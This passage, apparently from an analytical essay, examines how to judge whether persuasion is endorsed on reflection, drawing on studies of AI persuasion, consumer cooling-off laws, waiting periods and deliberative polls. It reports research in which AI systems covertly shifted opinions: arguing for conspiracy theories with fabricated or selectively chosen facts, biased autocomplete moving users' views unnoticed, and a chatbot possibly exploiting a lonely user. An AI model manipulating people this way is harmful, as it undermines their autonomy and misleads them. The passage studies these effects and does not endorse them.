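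In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, AI had initially shifted attitudes by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up. Much of the fading may happen early. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month.

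In a separate experiment, people who had talked to an AI gave on average 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group did. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

The 11 points may have disappeared because the new views faded or because people rejected them, as with the residents in the leaflet example, and these ratings can't show which. The surviving average of 1.9 points also doesn't show how many people kept a new view or whether they endorse it. Some of them may be relying on false claims without knowing it, because whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

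### Undoing a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tried to reverse an AI's effect on people's beliefs. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

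Participants who had heard the AI argue for the theory then read that it might have used fabricated information. They also had a second conversation, with a model that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. A standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results in the second study. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the second conversation.

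The correction worked much better here than the warehouse fire results would lead us to expect. The second conversation addressed the participant's own reasons, and it came within minutes, when forgetting was not yet a problem. The researchers didn't measure belief again later, so the old belief could have returned as participants forgot the correction. They also gave everyone both the written disclosure and the rebuttal, so we can't tell how much the disclosure alone reduced belief.

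The corrective conversation was itself persuasive, so belief falling below its starting point doesn't show that participants had merely shaken off the first conversation. In the fourth study, people whose AI had argued against the theory also had a corrective conversation, and they kept their lower belief. The corrections evidently didn't just cancel whatever had come before. That is reassuring when the theory is false, as about nine in ten were, but on a question of value there would be no comparable way to check whether the second conversation had gone too far.

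Rebutting false claims works only if the message contained some. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to argue for the theories using only accurate information, it failed in about 15% of conversations, often arguing against the theory instead. It still raised belief by about 4.6 points on average. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which leaves little for a claim-by-claim rebuttal to correct.

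Good influence can last too, so a lasting effect is not in itself a sign of exploitation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI talked to people who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The conversations took place within days of each event. Belief fell relative to control groups, and one to two months later participants also believed less in other conspiracy theories, in some analyses but not all.

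### Warnings that leave the effect in place

Some inputs contain no claims that anyone could retract. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, asked people to write about subjects such as the death penalty with an AI that suggested sentence endings favouring one side. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, the opinions people gave afterwards moved towards that side. Most didn't notice the bias or any effect on their views, and most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", The Transmitter reports. The opinions of people who saw similar suggestions as ordinary text moved less, so part of the effect came from writing with the suggestions.

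The second experiment warned participants about the bias, either before or after the task. Neither warning reduced the shift, though Williams-Ceci told PsyPost that the team had expected them to help (*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

The participants may not have seen anything to undo, so we can't conclude that they were helpless. By the time of the later warning, each had written a short essay, partly in their own words, for the view they now reported. Some may have thought that the assistant was biased but the argument was good, and others that the warning applied to other people. The attitude ratings don't reveal these reasons, so the researchers would have had to ask participants whether they accepted the assistant's influence on them.

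Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, came closer to separating the possibilities. They made a deepfake, a realistic fake video, in which a fictional official, John Carter, admits to taking a bribe. Viewers rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was fake on separate scales from −3 to +3. In a control version, slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

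In the second of their three experiments, viewers of the deepfake who got no warning gave an average guilt rating of 2.14. Those who were told beforehand that this specific video was fake gave 0.62, and the control group gave −0.29. The warning removed about 1.5 of the 2.4 points that the confession had added, leaving 0.9. Viewers also rated separately whether the video was fake, and it still influenced those who believed the warning.

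Each group had fewer than 50 people, and the official was fictional. A participant who knows that Carter exists only in the experiment may reasonably take a fake confession as a clue to the plot, and Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule this out. Other results are mixed. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also found that a specific warning only partly reduced judgments of guilt. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes planted false memories of political scandals, but a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in memories or beliefs after debriefing.

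### Endorsed, unnoticed or disavowed

An effect that persists after a correction may be one the person accepts, one they haven't noticed, or one they reject but can't get rid of.

| Surviving effect | Opinion still differs from the baseline group's | Person knows the input moved them | Person accepts this once they know how it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unnoticed | Yes | No | Not yet asked |
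| Disavowed and still active | Yes | Yes | No |

A single later rating can fill in only the first column, and only if there is a baseline group. Any of the three rows can produce the same rating. The verdict version of the test counts all three as acceptance, so its worst error is on the last. Suppose the woman learns that the video was staged and wishes she could trust her neighbour again, but still crosses the road when she sees him. Her rating of him a month later would suggest that she stands by the distrust.

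To fill in the other columns, a tester has to ask people about the influence as well as its subject. In the invented leaflet experiment, 53% of the optimized leaflet's readers still approved at the end, compared with 48% of the ordinary leaflet's readers. The researchers could then explain the optimization to the first group, ask whether they accepted its influence, and ask about the street again. If approval dropped to 48%, these readers had probably not noticed the effect until then. If it stayed at 53%, their answers about the influence would suggest whether they endorsed the effect or were unable to undo it. Readers of the ordinary leaflet should get a similar account of how council staff wrote theirs, in case any such explanation changes opinions.

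Asking people whether a message affected them, or whether they believe its claims, isn't enough. Most users of the biased writing assistant would have said it didn't affect them. Johnson and Seifert found the continued influence by asking readers why the fire was so fierce. Asking what was in the closet would have missed that influence in many of them. Similarly, residents who have disowned the leaflet might be asked how to spend a small road budget. If their choices still differ from those of similar people who read the ordinary leaflet, the one they disowned is still affecting them.

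Finding similar people is difficult, since those who object to the optimized leaflet may differ in many ways from those who don't. The researchers could avoid this by asking all the residents, before handing out either leaflet, whether they would accept being moved by wording that a program had tuned to win approval. They would then assign the leaflets at random among those who say no, so any difference that remains between the two groups at the end is an effect of a kind they had objected to. Their earlier objection is only evidence of what they would say on reflection, and some may change their minds when they see the actual wording.

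The tester should also ask again some months later, because people forget why they objected. The tester could first remind half of the residents how the program had chosen the leaflet's wording. If approval has risen only among those who weren't reminded, they have probably forgotten their objection rather than changed their minds.

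## Cooling-off periods and rights of withdrawal

Since the 1960s, legislators have applied a crude version of the reflective endorsement test to doorstep sales. The buyer signs while the salesman is in the living room, then has a few days to reconsider and cancel without owing anything. A buyer who does nothing is bound by the first decision. The main idealization is the extra time to think. This is the verdict version of the test, because buyers are asked to judge only the purchase and not how the salesman persuaded them.

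The persuasion could be elaborate. Jeff Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, reprints parts of an encyclopedia seller's script from Senate hearings in 1968. The visitor denies being a salesman and offers the set free, as advertising. He says the family only has to pay for yearly updates, at 9 cents a day for ten years, which comes to about $330. He then says that posting dimes for a decade is a nuisance and suggests paying the same total at 45 cents a day for two years.

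Senator Frank Moss argued in 1971 that high-pressure selling would lose its purpose if the purchase still had to make sense to the buyer "after mature reflection". On this theory, a cooling-off period could work even if hardly anyone cancelled, because sellers would stop pressuring people into purchases they would later cancel.

### How the rules work

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, people who buy goods or services online have 14 days to withdraw, as Crowell & Moring's *From Checkout To Opt-Out* (2026) explains. The right depends on the setting of the sale, so buyers don't have to show that anyone pressured them. The 14 days start on delivery for goods, and when the buyer makes the contract for most services. Traders must tell buyers about the right, and failing to do so extends the period by up to 12 months. Buyers can withdraw without giving a reason, but the contract stands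 if they do nothing.

Since 19 June 2026, online traders have also had to provide a withdrawal function that is easy to find and use. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* says buyers must be able to withdraw on the same website or app where they bought, though they can still use a form or an email. The lawyer Stéphanie De Smedt says the process has two steps. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the aim is to make withdrawing no more burdensome than buying, and notes that the function doesn't extend the right of withdrawal to any more contracts. Two days before the deadline, Crowell & Moring reported that Belgium had not yet put the requirement into national law.

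The American rule is narrower. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives buyers three business days to cancel a doorstep sale worth more than $25. Under the current text in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, the seller must provide a dated contract or receipt in the language of the sales pitch, supply a cancellation form, and tell the buyer aloud about the right to cancel. Silence again counts as acceptance. The three days run from the sale, so they may end before the goods arrive.

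### How few people cancel

In 2010 Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of these 155, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that 10% or more of their buyers cancelled.

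Buyers seem more likely to cancel when sellers tell them aloud that they can. Among sellers who never mentioned the right aloud, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who did. One seller explained his silence by saying that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation." Sovern also reports that sellers who mentioned the right were more than twice as likely to have cancellation rates above 1% (43% against 20%). That comparison is less reliable, because he counted 11 vague answers such as "very few" as rates of 1 to 5%, and all 11 came from sellers who mentioned the right. Counting them as below 1% would reduce the 43% to about 33%. Sellers also chose whether to mention the right, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

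Cancellation rates were already low in 1981, when nobody in an FTC-sponsored survey of more than 1,400 consumers had used the agency's rule to cancel. Only 28 buyers said they were less than very satisfied, and most of those did nothing about it. When the researchers asked why, 63% said they weren't that dissatisfied, 27% thought complaining would do no good, 27% didn't want to offend the salesperson and 19% found it too much trouble. Only the first reason comes close to endorsing the purchase, though these percentages are based on a couple of dozen people.

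Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that low use of the right to cancel could mean that sellers now offer better deals, or that the rules do no good. He doubts the first explanation because sellers are unlikely to fear something that rarely happens. The economist Fred McChesney suggested in 1984 that most doorstep customers were content all along. Cancellation rates alone can't show which explanation is right, and Sovern's survey probably missed the worst sellers because they had little reason to take his call.

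### Waiting before or undoing afterwards

A law can make people wait before a decision takes effect, or let it take effect and allow them to undo it. Congress switched from the first approach to the second while writing the Truth in Lending Act of 1968. The House wanted lenders to disclose their terms three days before taking a borrower's home as security. Negotiations with the Senate changed this to a right to cancel until midnight on the third business day afterwards, and the official report gave no reason for the change. As a result, a borrower who does nothing after reading the terms has a loan, whereas under the House version they would not have had one.

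*Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) compares a rule that makes buyers wait and then confirm with one that lets them return the product. In the model, buyers are sometimes motivated to use a product and sometimes not, and they may overestimate how long their present mood will last, which is called projection bias. A single firm understands this and sets its price accordingly.

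An invented example shows how the two rules can work. A firm sells an online fitness course that costs it nothing to supply. The course is worth $100 to people who are motivated when it starts and nothing to anyone else. At any moment 60% of people are motivated, whatever they felt earlier, so the course is worth $60 on average. People estimate the course's value as halfway between that average and what it would be worth in their present mood, so motivated people guess $80 and the others guess $30.

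With no rule, the firm can sell to 60 people in every 100 at $80, for $4,800, or to everyone at $30, for $3,000. It charges $80, and its buyers lose $20 each on average. If buyers have to confirm later, only the 36 who are motivated both times will pay $80. That brings in $2,880, so the firm does better by charging everyone $30, and buyers gain $30 each on average. If buyers can instead return the course once they know whether they want it, the firm's best price is $100. Motivated people order it, and the 36 who are still motivated keep it. The course is worth what they pay for it, so they neither gain nor lose. The table also shows what happens if 80% of people are motivated at any moment.

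| Rule | Price, 60% motivated | Average result for those who keep the course | Price, 80% motivated | Average result for those who keep the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | −$20 | $90 | −$10 |
| Wait and confirm | $30 | +$30 | $90 | −$10 |
| Right to return | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

When 80% of buyers are motivated, enough of them confirm their purchases for the firm to keep its high price, so a right to return protects buyers better than a confirmation requirement. Michel and Stenzel likewise find that neither rule is always better than the other or always benefits consumers. But they assume that buyers return whatever they turn out not to want, which real buyers often fail to do.

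### Waiting periods for handguns

Some American states make people wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a gun and receiving it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studied every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. It compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states, adjusting for income, age, alcohol consumption and other factors. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides.

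Luca and colleagues also looked at a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. Because these states had not chosen the policy, a local decision to get tough on crime is a less likely explanation for any change. Gun homicides again fell by an estimated 17%, with no significant change in homicides by other means. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11% in the longer period and 6% in the shorter one, but the longer-period result did not hold up when the researchers allowed for a separate trend in each state.

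RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides as moderate. But a later analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimated that from the fifth year after a waiting period began, firearm homicides were 0.99 times what they would otherwise have been (95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). The 17% reduction reported in the 2017 study would be a ratio of 0.83, which is outside that interval, so the true effect on homicide may be much smaller than that study suggests.

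Even a large effect would be only indirect evidence about reflection. Luca and colleagues suggest that a delay might outlast a buyer's anger, suicidal impulse or opportunity to use the gun, or might deter people with a temporary bad motive from buying one. A man who is just as angry a week later, but whose intended victim has left town, hasn't changed his mind. The wait may still have saved a life, which is a good reason for the law whether or not he would endorse it.

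### Why silence is weak evidence

People become attached to what they have. Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. Of those given a mug, 89% kept it, while only 10% of those given chocolate swapped it for a mug. Keeping the mug was therefore poor evidence of preferring it, because what people ended up with depended mostly on what they were given first. Another study found a similar effect from merely holding a restaurant coupon, so buyers may grow attached to an encyclopedia before it arrives.

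People also tend to discount signs that they chose badly once they have decided. Some mean to cancel but forget, or find they have less time than they expected. A right to cancel may even help the seller, since a doubtful customer can sign now and plan to think later. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought the right made people more willing to buy, although 58% didn't.

Cancelling can also be difficult. One witness told the FTC that he tried to cancel a magazine subscription and found that the company's office did not exist. When he threatened to stop his cheque, the seller threatened to damage his credit rating. A seller who stays in touch can renew the original pressure. If the poker site messages Nadia every evening of her cooling-off period, she never gets the calm the period is supposed to provide.

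Suppose 30 of every 100 buyers would reject their purchase on reflection, but only 3 of those 30 cancel. Of the 97 buyers who don't cancel, 27 would reject the purchase, or 28%. That is barely lower than the original 30%, so not cancelling is almost no evidence that a buyer would endorse the purchase on reflection.

Now suppose the sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it. Of the 30 buyers who would reject the purchase, 3 confirm out of habit or politeness. Of the 70 who would endorse it, 42 confirm and 28 never get round to it. Only 3 of the 45 who confirm, or about 7%, would reject the purchase, so confirming is fairly good evidence of endorsement. But silence is still weak evidence either way, because 27 of the 55 silent buyers would reject the purchase and 28 would endorse it. Those 28 also lose something they wanted.

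In 1970, the National Consumer Law Center proposed a rule of this kind, under which a sale away from the seller's premises would not bind buyers until they affirmed it in writing. Paul Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports research in which people offered a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when they thought the alternative was better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked if they still wanted to opt in.

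Cancelling is not clear evidence of exploitation either. Supporters of the American rules wanted buyers to have time to compare prices, so someone who cancels may have found the same saucepans for less. Buyers don't have to give a reason for cancelling, but the reason would matter under the influence version of the test.

### People who had already decided

A delay also burdens people who would not have changed their minds. A 1974 American law made home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving a statement of costs and completing the purchase. Some people suspected that lenders were making the delays worse to discredit the law. Angry buyers surrounded Senator William Proxmire, one of the law's best-known supporters, at a football game, and Congress later shortened the wait.

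Compulsory waits in medicine are more contentious. When Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for a sterilization, the patient generally has to wait 30 days after signing the consent form. The federal government introduced the wait in the 1970s, after it emerged that doctors had sterilized poor women under pressure or without their consent. The wait protects a woman whose doctor hands her the form during labour. But a woman who decided years ago but signs only three weeks before her due date usually can't have the operation while she is in hospital for the birth. The federal rule doesn't apply to patients with private insurance.

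Several American states have required waits of one to three days before an abortion, while the Netherlands abolished its compulsory five-day wait in 2023. Supporters of these laws argue that the decision is serious and that a right to reverse it afterwards would be useless. Opponents argue that most patients have decided before they reach the clinic, and that a second visit means lost wages and more travel and may delay them past a legal time limit. Counting the patients who don't return can't settle the dispute, because some will have changed their minds and others won't have been able to afford the journey.

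### Making silence more informative

The EU's withdrawal function should help somewhat by reducing the number of people who keep a purchase only because they can't find out how to cancel it. Starting the cooling-off period on delivery also helps, since buyers can then judge the product itself. In the 1981 survey, about 82% of buyers had not received their goods within three days.

A reminder near the end of the period would reach people who had forgotten. Someone other than the seller should send it and ask buyers whether they want to keep the purchase or cancel it, with both answers equally easy to give. The seller should not contact buyers in the meantime except to answer questions. A regulator should count people who ignore the reminder as a separate group, not as satisfied buyers.

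A regulator could also measure inertia directly by randomly assigning some buyers to a contract that stands unless they cancel and others to one that lapses unless they confirm. In the invented example above, 97% would keep the purchase under the first contract and 45% under the second, so the 52-point difference would come from the contract they were assigned. Comparing customers of a high-pressure seller with people who bought the same product in a shop would supply the baseline. Briefly asking buyers whether they accept how the seller persuaded them would help separate those who felt exploited from those who found a better price.

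Letting people waive the wait would help those who have already decided, but sellers can abuse waivers. One business told Sovern's assistants that it explained to customers how to give up their right to cancel so that work could start immediately. A waiver would be more credible if the buyer signed it before meeting the salesman.

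## Deliberative polls and estimates of informed opinion

A deliberative poll gives people time, information and others to debate with, whereas a cooling-off period gives buyers only time. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring its members together for a few days to learn about and discuss an issue, and then repeat the survey. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method, and he and others have run dozens of these polls since 1994.

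According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, ordinary polls mostly record surface impressions of sound bites and headlines, because people have little reason to study a question when they are one voice among millions. Fishkin wants to know what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the question. In the terms of the reflective endorsement test, a deliberative poll's first survey records immediate judgments, and researchers then carry out the idealization, instead of imagining it, by having participants deliberate for a weekend.

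### How a deliberative poll works

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample and survey it before anyone has seen any material.
2. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issue checks a briefing document for accuracy and balance. The document gives arguments for and against each proposal.
3. Participants travel to one place, usually for a weekend. Researchers assign them at random to small groups, each with a moderator who has instructions not to reveal any opinions.
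4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views, who answer them in front of all the participants.
5. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in confidence. Nobody asks the groups to vote or to reach agreement.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires but doesn't take part, so that researchers can allow for changes that would have happened anyway.

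Some polls add a third questionnaire. For a European poll in 2007, Fishkin and Luskin planned to survey participants again on arrival, which helps separate the effect of reading and preparing at home from the effect of the event.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares them with a control group of 844. Both groups rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, most Democrats began on one side and most Republicans on the other, with at least 15% of each party at the extreme of its side.

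The table gives average ratings for five of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
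| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, but slightly further apart on the Green New Deal. The control group's ratings hardly changed. Participants also felt warmer toward the other party, by 13 or 14 points on a scale called a feeling thermometer.

Some of these changes are very large. Support for the newborns' bond among Democrats fell from 62% to 21%, and the share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying for legal residence fell from 79% to 40%. Convergence doesn't show that people were judging better, because two groups can converge on a mistake. Participants became more sympathetic to immigrants even though the organizers had tried to balance the material. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances without legal status and talked about them. A critic could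 call that an emotional appeal, but on Sobel's account it may be the sort of information a person needs, because it shows what a policy is like for someone living under it.

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again the following July. They averaged each person's ratings on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average fell from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend, then rose to 4.0 by July. On the economy, it rose from 4.3 to 4.8, then returned to 4.3. The effect on policy opinions, measured against the control group, appears to have vanished by July.

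The researchers say this doesn't undermine the poll as a way of consulting the public, since it is meant to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence, but it depends on choosing to count people's views at that point rather than later. As with the leaflets, we can't tell from the later ratings whether participants had rejected their weekend views or forgotten the arguments.

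The change in voting intentions seemed to last longer. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. But the participants were already more liberal than the control group before the weekend, by about a third of a point on the ten-point score, and more of them had degrees. Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to build a model that predicts votes from people's earlier opinions and characteristics, and found that participants with moderately liberal scores favoured Biden more than the model predicted. The model can't account for unmeasured characteristics of people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas talking about politics.

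### Separating discussion from information

Participants in a deliberative poll read, listen to experts, talk to strangers and know that researchers will ask for their opinions again. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, tested how much the event itself contributes. Before the discussions, 133 residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut received briefings on whether to expand a local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new commercial developments. The researchers randomly chose which question each group would discuss first, then surveyed everyone after the first session, when half had discussed only the airport and half only the taxes. Each half could therefore serve as a control group for the other.

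People who discussed tax sharing changed their views on it dramatically, while those who only read about it did not change theirs, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport in the previous year but had mentioned tax sharing only seven times, so people had probably already done much of their thinking about the airport. Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation changes opinions more on less prominent issues, though two issues are weak evidence for a general rule.

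A larger experiment in Tanzania added a group that received only information. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,001 adults about what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. They showed 702 of them a half-hour video of the arguments, and invited 401 of those to a two-day deliberation in Dar es Salaam, which 370 attended. In telephone interviews some weeks later, people who had only seen the video held much the same opinions as people who had seen nothing. Those invited to deliberate had become 0.27 standard deviations more favourable to exporting the gas and 0.29 less favourable to handing out the revenue as cash. They still wanted to spend the money rather than save it.

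Sandefur and colleagues attribute the change in opinion to deliberation rather than information. Their design doesn't quite establish this, because the two days of deliberation included long sessions with experts. The video alone raised scores on a quiz about the gas by 0.13 standard deviations, while the video and deliberation together raised them by 0.33, so some of the change in opinion could come from learning more. To isolate the effect of discussion, the researchers would have needed another group that heard the experts for two days without discussing what they said.

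### Predicting what informed people would think

Bringing hundreds of people together is expensive. A cheaper method needs only an ordinary survey. Researchers compare the opinions of people who know a lot about politics with those of similar people who know less, and use the difference to predict what everyone would think if they were better informed.

In an invented survey, 1,000 residents say whether they approve of closing the street to cars, and take a quiz about the plan. A researcher fits this equation to their answers:

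approval = 0.50 + 0.30K − 0.10D − 0.40KD

K is the share of quiz questions a person gets right, and D is 1 for drivers and 0 for everyone else. The last term allows knowledge to affect drivers differently from everyone else. Both groups get half the questions right on average. The researcher predicts informed opinion by setting K to 1 for everyone.

| | Number | Approve now | Predicted if fully informed |
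|---|---|---|---|
| Non-drivers | 400 | 65% | 80% |
| Drivers | 600 | 35% | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 47% | 50% |

The total rises by only 3 points because a large gain among non-drivers partly cancels against a loss among drivers.

In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes a 1996 study in which he compared people's votes in presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with the votes they would have cast if "fully informed". He estimated that a voter's chance of supporting a candidate differed from the informed prediction by about 10 percentage points on average. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with informed voters. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy questions in 1998 and concluded that surveys can misrepresent what the public would want if fully informed, because some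 social groups know much more about politics than others.

The main weakness of the method is that informed people may differ from uninformed people in ways the equation leaves out. In the invented survey, the non-drivers who know most about the plan might be cyclists, who studied it because they want a safer route. Suppose 90% of cyclists and 50% of other non-drivers approve, however much they know. If three-quarters of the non-drivers with perfect quiz scores are cyclists, and none of those who score zero are, approval will rise from 50% among the least informed to 80% among the best informed. The equation fits these figures exactly, but learning about the plan has not changed anyone's mind. A researcher who had asked about cycling could correct the error, but the survey may always have missed another difference.

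In 2001 Martin Gilens avoided this problem by giving randomly chosen people specific facts, such as how little of the American budget goes to foreign aid. Their policy opinions differed from those of people who weren't given the facts. He also found that people with good general knowledge often lacked the facts relevant to a particular policy, so a general quiz may not accurately measure who is informed about it.

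### Polarization, domination and the briefing

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. If seven people in a group of ten favour closing the street, the group will probably hear more arguments for closing it than against. People also compare themselves with the others and shift their views to fit in. Critics also say that men, and people with more money or education, will sway everyone else towards their opinions.

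Fishkin's reply is that deliberative polls counteract both of Sunstein's mechanisms. The briefing and the moderator supply arguments that a lopsided group would miss, and confidential questionnaires without a show of hands reduce the pressure to conform. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, tested this reply with data from 21 deliberative polls. They looked at 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue, and measured three changes on a scale from 0 to 1:

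- homogenization, when opinions within the group become less spread out;
- polarization, when the group's average moves toward whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start;
- domination, when the average moves toward the initial view of members who are male, better educated or richer.

If social pressure drove the discussions, homogenization, polarization and domination should all be common and strong. Homogenization occurred in about 60% of cases. Polarization occurred in 45%, so groups moved away from the nearer extreme a little more often than toward it. Domination occurred in 45% to 49%, depending on the kind of advantage. The average changes in all three were close to zero, although individuals changed their ratings by an average of a fifth of the scale.

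Other studies had similar results. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) reports a large experiment that randomly assigned people to small groups and found changes that didn't fit Sunstein's prediction. In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that people moved toward the views of their group's initial majority, its men or its facilitator. They contrast this with an earlier study of discussions about oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the group leaders largely determined the results. Fishkin holds the trademark on "Deliberative Polling" and is an author of many of the studies, so independent replications would be valuable.

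These findings apply to deliberative polls, which are only one kind of discussion. Luskin and colleagues expect more homogenization in citizens' juries and other designs that ask a group to agree. Everyday conversation also differs from deliberative polls, because people mostly talk to those who think as they do.

Luskin and colleagues also argue, more ambitiously, that people who weigh the merits of a proposal probably move toward their full-consideration attitude, which is the one they would hold with unlimited information and thought. This definition resembles those in full-information accounts. Nobody can observe a full-consideration attitude, but they argue that the near absence of the three distortions suggests that participants were mostly weighing the merits.

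A slanted briefing could produce the same near-zero averages. Suppose half the groups start at 0.4 and half at 0.6, and a one-sided booklet pushes every group up by 0.1. The first half move away from their nearer extreme and the second half move toward theirs, so average polarization is zero even though the booklet has biased everyone. The three measures are good at detecting pressure within groups, but they can miss an influence that affects all groups alike.

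The main protection against a slanted briefing is the committee that checks it. In Tanzania, researchers, industry, civil society, government agencies and politicians from the three major parties gave input on the video's script and approved it. That should catch most partisan bias, but it may miss an assumption they all share. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* accepts that the claim to provide "good conditions" needs continual questioning. Researchers could test that claim by having two rival committees each write a briefing and randomly assigning groups to one or the other. If the groups reached similar verdicts, the choice of briefing would matter less. If they didn't, the researchers would have two informed public opinions and no neutral way to choose between them.

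### AI mediators and simulated citizens

In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind reported experiments with the Habermas Machine, a language model that acts as a mediator. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a divisive question, such as immigration or childcare. The system drafted several statements meant to express common ground, predicted how each member would rank them, and selected the one with the best overall support. Members then criticized that statement, and the system revised it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward.

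This looks promising as a way of reaching a compromise, but it is weaker as a way of finding out what people would think on reflection. Members exchanged opinions only through the machine, which didn't supply a briefing or check their facts. Their task was also to agree, so some convergence was to be expected for the reason Luskin and colleagues give. And the system selects statements by how much it predicts people will like them, which is a form of immediate approval. A vague statement could score well because everyone can read their own view into it.

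In 2023, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed training a language model on records of small representative groups deliberating about questions of value with help from AI assistants. The model could then simulate how such a group would deliberate about a new question, far more cheaply and quickly than people could. Leike presented the proposal, which starts from actual deliberations, as a step toward Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

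Developers could check such a simulation by withholding some of the real deliberations from training and testing whether the model predicted their results. This check would work best on questions similar to those in the training records. Errors would be hard to notice on unfamiliar questions, where a simulation would be most useful. The model would also learn any bias in the original briefings and repeat it in every simulated group, much as Christiano's agent would inherit the flaws in its operator's ratings.

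AI companies have also used deliberative polls with real people. In 2023 Meta and the Stanford lab asked about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave. After deliberating, most accepted that chatbots could be human-like as long as users knew they were talking to an AI. In 2025 the lab announced a similar forum on AI agents with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Results like these can help a company write general rules. But a human-like chatbot may have exploited a lonely man who spent his savings on it, even if he knew it was an AI and most people approve of the rule that allowed it.

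### From a population to one person

A deliberative poll estimates what a population would think about certain proposals after one particular procedure. The statistical method estimates what the population would think if everyone answered like the well-informed people who resemble them. Neither method measures whether a message exploited the person who received it.

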